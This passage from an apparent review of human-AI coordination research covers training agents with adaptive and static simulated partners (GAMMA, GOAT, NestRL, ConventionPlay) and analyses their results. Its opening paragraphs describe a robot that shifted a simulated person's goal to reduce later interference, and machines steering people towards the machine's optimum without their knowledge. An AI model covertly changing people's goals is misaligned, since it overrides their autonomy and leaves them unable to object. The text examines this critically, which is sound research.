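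Changing what someone believes about a robot arm also seems less troubling than changing what they want. A person can check a belief about the arm against the arm itself, and a person who understands the arm better needs the robot less. But the same method can change both beliefs and goals. In a simulation by Tian and colleagues, a simulated person wants to put an object in a tray without noticing that the tray is too full. The robot was rewarded only for getting the object to the right tray and for interfering as little as possible, yet it interfered strongly at the start because this changed the person's goal and made later interference unnecessary. The researchers assumed that the robot knew the right tray, and without that assumption the same behaviour would be hard to defend.

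People may also be unable to object to being influenced, because they don't notice it. Participants in the arm study couldn't tell that the teaching had helped them, and they might not have noticed if it had done harm. Chasnov and colleagues used a machine to move people to the machine's own optimum, and those people had no way of knowing its goal.

In the table-carrying study, a spoken command worked better than pushing and didn't reduce trust. With a command, the person knows what the robot wants and can refuse. But participants couldn't check whether the robot was right, and they might have followed a bad command just as readily. The robot also couldn't take in their reasons. If someone had explained why the table should go the other way, its model would have recorded only that they hadn't complied.

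## Training against simulated partners that adapt

A designer who has neither a rule for how people learn nor recordings of them learning can still train an agent with many simulated partners and let it work out how each one behaves. Most work of this kind uses static partners, but a few recent studies use partners that respond to what the agent does.

### Populations of static partners

Fictitious co-play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no human data. The designer trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies of each at several stages of training. Early copies play badly and late ones play well, so a new agent that trains with all of them meets a range of conventions and skill levels. It looks for the policy

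A_pop = argmax_A Σ_z P(z) · J(A, M_z),

where M_z is partner z and P(z) is the probability of drawing that partner for a game. Later methods spread the population more widely. One of them, MEP, rewards the partners for behaving in varied ways. Another, CoMeDi, looks for partners who do badly with one another.

A population of this kind still has only a limited number of partners. GAMMA, the method in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, replaces it with a generative model. One neural network compresses each recorded game into a few numbers, z, that describe a player's style. Another predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. After fitting both networks, the researchers draw a random z for every training game, and the second network plays as a partner with that style. A z between two recorded styles can produce a partner who mixes them.

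The researchers tested the agents with 80 people, who each played a series of 60-second games with different agents in random order. The games took place in Counter Circuit and a new version of that kitchen, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the pot. In the new kitchen, an agent trained directly with the MEP population averaged 64 points, while one trained with a generative model of the same population averaged 88. The best version of GAMMA also used a small set of human recordings to draw z from the more human-like styles. It beat the best earlier method by 60 percent in Counter Circuit and 43 percent in the new kitchen.

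Training against a clone, as Carroll and colleagues did, was the best earlier method in the new kitchen, although it had ranked below training against simulated populations in previous studies. A generative model also can't produce behaviour that is missing from its data. The CoMeDi population never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the model fitted to it.

In *GAMMA*'s training, most randomly drawn partners are ones the agent can already handle. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, let an adversary choose z instead. An adversary that simply wants a low score will pick useless partners. When the researchers tried this, it kept returning to one group of poor partners, such as one who stood still in a corner. They therefore reward the adversary for regret:

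regret(z) = J(M_z, M_z) − J(A, M_z).

The first term is the score of partner z with a copy of itself. The partner in the corner scores nothing with its copy either, so choosing it produces no regret. High regret means that the partner can cook well but the agent can't yet cook with it. The generative model stays frozen, which prevents the adversary from inventing partners who sabotage the game.

The researchers tested this method, GOAT, with 40 people. In the kitchen with two soups, it scored 38 percent above the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, it did not differ significantly from GAMMA. The researchers compared GOAT with a version of GAMMA that uses no human recordings. This is fair to both methods but leaves out the version that had scored highest in 2024.

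The agents made real gains with human players, but the players changed partners every game, so the scores measure first encounters. The GAMMA researchers warn that people can hide an agent's weaknesses by doing the work themselves. They also asked for ratings, which mostly agreed with the scores.

### Why variety does not teach influence

Each of these partners keeps the same z for a whole game, because the designer has fixed z′ = z in the learning rule L(z′ | z, s, a), whatever the agent does. An agent can still affect a static partner's next move by changing the kitchen, such as by putting a plate within reach. But it never trains with a partner who will later act differently in the same situation because of how the agent has behaved. The generative partners do take the game's history as input, but those fitted to simulated populations learned from agents with fixed policies.

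The onion game shows what this costs. Suppose that an agent with a memory trains for sessions of 20 rounds with static partners, of whom 70 percent always carry and 30 percent always pass. Its best policy is to carry in the first round and then do whatever the partner did. This earns

0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 190 = 141 points

on average, slightly more than the 139.8 it would earn by passing first. The agent adapts perfectly to everyone it trained with.

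The agent, trained only with static partners, now meets a person who starts by carrying and has an adaptability of 0.5. Both carry, and the team earns 120. If the agent had kept trying to pass, the person would soon have joined in and the team would have earned about 180. The agent could not have learned this in training, because trying to pass with a partner who carried earned nothing in every game. Adding more kinds of static partner would not help, because none of them would switch to passing in response to the agent.

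GOAT's adversary also would not pair a carrying partner with an agent that carries. That partner earns 120 with its own copy and the same 120 with the agent, so the regret is zero. The adversary responds to the agent only by choosing another partner for another game. Nothing in the agent's training rewards it for changing how a partner behaves during a game.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) also argues that training with many kinds of partner isn't enough as teams grow, and proposes an agent that uses its influence to steer the team. Li's master's thesis, *From Following to Leading* (2026), likewise aims for agents that both adapt to a team and help shape how it works.

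### A change the agent did not cause

Some agents can cope with a partner who changes. *CooT* (Coordination Transformers, 2025) presents an agent that learns to coordinate "in context", adjusting to a partner from the record of their play without retraining. It outperformed other methods with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked and did best in an evaluation with people.

One way to test an agent like this is to replace its partner partway through and count the episodes until the score recovers. This measures how quickly the agent notices a change and adjusts to it. But the experimenter decides when the partner changes, so the learning rule is L(z′ | z), which does not depend on the agent's action.

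Suppose an experimenter replaces a partner who carries onions with one who passes them after round 10. The agent does best by carrying for ten rounds and passing once it notices the swap. Passing earlier would only lose points, since the swap comes at round 10 regardless. But a person who adapts switches to passing because the agent started passing first. An agent could therefore recover from every swap within a round or two and still carry onions indefinitely with someone who would have learned to pass.

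A researcher can test whether a partner is changing in response to the agent by pairing the same partner with two agents that behave differently. If the partner changes at the same moment with both, the agents didn't cause the change.

### Partners trained to follow

*NestRL* describes a way to produce partners whose behaviour depends on the agent's. The researchers use a version of Overcooked in which two cooks on opposite sides of a counter make one of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side. The cooks chop their ingredients and put them on a shared plate, and the cook on the right delivers it. The cooks have 40 time steps and no way to talk. All three salads are worth the same, but a tomato on one side and an onion on the other make nothing. The same two partners play five episodes in a row, which the researchers call a round.

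Training has three levels:

1. At level 0, the researchers write three simple programs by hand. Each makes one particular salad by the shortest route and ignores its partner.
2. At level 1, reinforcement learning trains partners to work with all three programs. A level-1 partner doesn't know which program it has met, so it has to watch and then join in. Its network has a memory that lasts for the five episodes.
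3. At level 2, the researchers freeze ten level-1 partners and train the final agent with them.

Freezing a partner means its network's weights stop changing. The partner can still adapt in a limited sense, because its memory lets it choose a salad based on what the agent has been doing, but it can't learn a fourth salad or get faster with practice. The level-2 agent's network also summarises the history of play, and the agent learns from experience how its actions affect the partner's choice, so nobody has to write down L.

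In the onion game, one level-0 program would always pass and the other would always carry. Level-1 partners would learn to copy whatever they saw. An agent trained with these copiers would discover that if it keeps passing, they pass too, which earns 10 points a round.

The levels limit how far partners reason about each other, as Loftin and Oliehoek suggested. This excludes the unrestricted adaptive partners in their impossibility result.

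The training produced a clear division of roles that the researchers hadn't programmed. In 85.5 percent of episodes, level-1 partners waited until the program had settled on a salad before settling on one themselves, typically five steps later. The level-2 agent learned to go first, and did so in about four out of five episodes with new level-1 partners. When it led, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84 percent of the time.

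### The argument about private signals

A simpler way to get partners that adapt is to train two agents together and let both keep learning. But they may invent a private code. For example, two agents cooking together might start using a step to the left to mean "tomato", and then fail with any partner who doesn't know the code.

The theorem in *NestRL* says that training in levels prevents such codes. It defines a signalling convention as a solution that relies on an arbitrary protocol unrelated to the task and works with no other solution. It then makes three assumptions:

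- The hand-written programs at level 0 use no signalling conventions.
- At each level, the new agent maximizes its average reward with at least two partners from the level below, and some single policy is a perfect partner for every one of them.
- The partners from the level below stay frozen.

Let V_j(A) be agent A's expected reward with partner j, and V_j* the most that any agent could earn with that partner. For k equally likely partners,

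(1/k) · Σ V_j(A) ≤ (1/k) · Σ V_j*.

The two sides are equal only if A is a best response to every partner. By assumption, some policy is a best response to every partner, so any policy with the highest average must be one too. The new agent therefore forms a solution with each of its partners. If it used a private code, it could succeed only with partners who used the same code, and no partner in the level below does. So the new agent has no private code either, and the same reasoning applies to the next level.

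The middle assumption is hard to meet. In the onion game, one static partner always passes and another always carries. The best responses to them earn 200 and 120 points over 20 rounds, an average of 160. But an agent that doesn't know which partner it has met must lose the first round with one of them, so it can average at most 157. No policy is a best response to both, so the theorem doesn't apply. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) notes the same difficulty, that an agent may have to give up some reward to find out who its partner is. The assumption is more plausible in the salad kitchen, where a short wait does little harm as long as the plate goes out in time.

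Even without the theorem, we know that a frozen partner can't help an agent invent a code during training. But the agent can still learn to depend on its partners' quirks, and the theorem doesn't show that level-1 partners behave like people.

For comparison, the researchers trained nine agents jointly, each with its own partner. These agents succeeded in 100 percent of episodes with that partner but in only 18.75 percent with partners from other training runs. The success rates of the six designs trained in levels were between 4.9 and 27.7 percentage points lower with new partners than with familiar ones.

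The large drop may have causes other than private codes. Two jointly trained agents may have settled on different salads, which would happen in two thirds of pairings if all three salads were equally common. Agents that had settled on the same salad also often failed together, which the researchers take as a sign of private codes. But Gessler and colleagues found that unfamiliar situations caused many such failures in ordinary Overcooked, and the same could be true here. The new partners in the other comparison were also easier to work with because they had learned to follow.

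### Results with simulated partners

To separate the effect of the training from that of the network's design, the researchers trained each of six designs twice, once with the static level-0 programs and once with adaptive level-1 partners. They then tested both versions with ten new level-1 partners. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the team delivered a salad.

| Design | How it keeps track of its partner | Trained with static partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
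|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Earns extra reward for identifying its training partner | 56 | 83 |
| Generalist | Has a general memory, with no separate model of the partner | 53 | 87 |
| LIAM | Learns to predict the partner's observations and actions, and forgets between episodes | 50 | 70 |
| LIAMX | The same, but remembers across episodes | 35 | 92 |
| LILI | Summarises the previous episode | 44 | 68 |
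| The researchers' own | Summarises the whole round | 63 | 82 |

The baseline designs succeeded about 95 percent of the time with static partners. They had learned to wait and follow, so if their partner also waited, the pair made no salad. When the baselines trained with static partners met the new level-1 partners, they went first in only 23 to 46 percent of episodes. Testing only with static partners would have missed a loss of 40 points or more.

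Every design improved when it trained with adaptive partners. The researchers report significant gains for four of the six in partner-by-partner comparisons, but not for PACE and LILI, though their averages rose by 27 and 24 points. Three of the other designs scored at least as high as the researchers' own, and LIAMX went from last place to first. The training partners mattered more than the network. The scores don't rank the designs exactly, because the researchers tested each design with level-1 partners of that same design.

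The test partners also came from the same procedure as the training partners. The researchers used different random seeds and picked the two groups so that members of one worked poorly with members of the other, which made the test harder than one with near-copies of the training partners. But all the test partners had learned to cook by following the same three programs.

This makes them fairly easy to lead, since an agent mostly needs to choose something and stick to it. A hand-written program that always made the tomato salad might do as well as the level-2 agent, because level-1 partners trained to follow such programs. Results from an agent built on the language model GPT-6.1 Sol support this suspicion. The agent had no training in the game and chose among ready-made skills such as "pick up" and "chop", yet it succeeded in 89 percent of episodes with the same kind of partners, significantly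 better than the 82 percent of the researchers' own agent.

The researchers therefore added a harder kitchen with six salads, in which each partner could make only two, so a stubborn leader fails with most partners. The level-2 agent succeeded in 77 percent of episodes, compared with 28 to 41 percent for the baselines trained with static partners. The language-model agent fell to 33 percent, but improved from 16 percent in the first episode of a round to 46 percent in the fifth.

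According to the researchers, the level-2 agent succeeds by picking up an ingredient, holding it, and watching how its partner responds. A partner who can use the ingredient typically picks up one of its own after 12 steps, while a partner who can't takes 29. If the partner can't use the ingredient, the agent switches 61 percent of the time to one the partner can use.

Probing explains less of the agent's success than this suggests. Most of the success came from choosing a suitable ingredient first, which the agent did in 87 percent of episodes. When its first choice was wrong, it succeeded in only 21 percent of the episodes in which it switched ingredients, and never succeeded when it didn't switch. An agent that guessed which of the three types of partner it had in the first of five episodes, then remembered the answer for the other four, would be right (1/3 + 4)/5 of the time, which is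 also 87 percent. The match may be a coincidence, but memory between episodes seems to matter at least as much as probing within them.

Training with adaptive partners also helped in a second game, in which two agents must stand beside the same piece of fruit and pick it up at the same moment. The level-2 agent succeeded 86 percent of the time with new adaptive partners, compared with 58 percent for the best baseline. The level-2 agent also succeeded 94 percent of the time with static partners, even though it had trained only with adaptive ones.

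The exact figures deserve some caution because they differ between two versions of the work. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), an earlier short version, reported 90 percent success with eight new partners, while the later version reported 82 percent with ten. LIAM, a baseline, failed every time in the earlier test but reached 50 percent in the later one, although its partners were meant to be trained the same way. Baseline results evidently depend a great deal on how researchers set the baselines up.

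### Twenty-five people

The researchers then compared the level-2 agent with PACE, which they call the strongest baseline, in a study with 25 people. Each person played two rounds of five episodes with each agent. People delivered the salad in 79.6 percent of episodes when paired with the level-2 agent, compared with 52.0 percent with PACE (p = .024). They also rated the level-2 agent as more adaptive (p = .018) and felt less rushed with it.

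The direction of the result is encouraging, but its size is very uncertain. The reported test implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 51 percentage points for the difference. The baselines in the main comparison also differ from the level-2 agent in both design and training, because they were trained with static partners. Pairing people with versions of PACE trained each way would show how much the training contributes.

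Over the five episodes of a round, deliveries became more frequent with the level-2 agent but stayed about as frequent with PACE, and the difference between the trends was significant (p = .008). The researchers attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the person, but the person may equally have been adapting to the agent, as should happen when an agent leads. Erasing the agent's memory after every episode would help to separate the two explanations, because any remaining improvement would have to come from the person.

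The participants' preparation may have favoured an agent that leads. Before the main rounds, they practised for eleven episodes with rule-based partners, and they read in the instructions that the AI might prefer different recipes. They earned a bonus only for rounds in which all five episodes succeeded. Level-1 partners learn in a similar way, by meeting programs with fixed preferences and earning reward for going along with them. People who hadn't had this practice, or who cared which salad they made, might have followed the agent less readily.

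Each episode also lasted only 40 seconds, and the whole study took about 15 minutes. People had enough time to agree on a salad, but little time to form habits, lose skills or tire of being led.

### Leading towards a better convention

All the salads in that study were worth the same, so the agent had to get its partner to agree on any one of them. In the onion game, the partners do agree, but they miss the gain because they settle on the worse convention.

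The NestRL researchers name a study of this case by Sriraman and colleagues as the closest to their own work. Sriraman and colleagues compare the case to a meeting between two strangers who each speak several languages. One of them may try a few languages to find out which they share, then propose the one that works best. An agent that merely adapts will continue in whatever language the other person started with.

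Their method, ConventionPlay, also has three levels, but it differs from NestRL in two ways. First, the level-1 partners have limited repertoires. For each of these partners, the researchers pick one level-0 agent and train the partner only with level-0 agents that score no higher than the chosen one when paired with copies of themselves. Some partners can therefore follow the best convention, while others can follow only poorer ones. Second, the final agent trains with both level-0 and level-1 partners, so it encounters partners that never adapt as well as partners that do.

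The researchers measure how much of the possible reward the agent gets with a given partner:

efficiency = J(A, partner) / J*(partner).

For an adaptive partner, J* is the reward from the best convention in that partner's repertoire. An agent that settles for a worse convention scores below 100 percent even if the two coordinate flawlessly, so the measure is useful for detecting missed reward.

They tested ConventionPlay in a repeated matching game and in a game where two players must meet at one of four landmarks. Each game had one version in which every convention gave the same reward and another in which some gave more. The table shows the average efficiency with adaptive partners not used in training.

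| Game | Payoffs | ConventionPlay | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Equal | 89.8 | 87.2 |
| Matching | Unequal | 75.2 | 65.4 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Equal | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Unequal | 88.8 | 81.1 |

The advantage appears mainly in games with unequal payoffs, as expected if it comes from steering the partner. In one example from the landmark game, the agent heads for the most valuable landmark, then for the second most valuable, and its adaptive partner changes direction to join it. With a static partner, the agent tries the better landmark and then gives in.

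The other methods included a best response to the level-0 population and a version of fictitious co-play. Both trained with a variety of partners, but none of those partners adapted. The results come from only three training runs per method, in small games with simulated partners, so they are better evidence that training with adaptive partners helps than of how much it helps.

In the matching game with unequal payoffs, two copies of the agent playing together reached an efficiency of 60.4, the lowest of the four methods, while the best pair reached 91.7. A plausible reason is that each copy tries to lead and takes the other's moves as a sign of what the other can do. A person who has also decided to take charge could cause the same problem. NestRL has no partners of this kind either, since its level-1 partners mostly wait.

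### How soon a partner gives way

An agent that trains with adaptive partners also learns how long persuasion takes. In the onion game, suppose half the training partners always carry, and the other half start by carrying but copy the agent after one round. In sessions of 100 rounds, the best policy is to pass twice, then keep passing if the partner has started passing by the second round and carry from then on if not. This policy averages 789 points, compared with 600 for always carrying and 495 for always passing.

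Now the agent meets a person with an adaptability of 0.1. Nine times out of ten, this person is still carrying in the second round, so the agent takes them for someone who never changes and stops passing. The two then earn 6 points a round for most of the session. If the agent had kept passing, they would have earned about 900 points. The agent learned in training that partners can change, but also that those who can will do so at once.

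Adding slower followers to the population would make the agent more patient, but it would then waste more rounds on people who won't change. The right mixture depends on how many people are slow and how many are stubborn, and the designer can't learn this from simulated partners. The NestRL researchers plan to base future level-1 partners on data from people, which would mean recording how people respond to an agent that persists.
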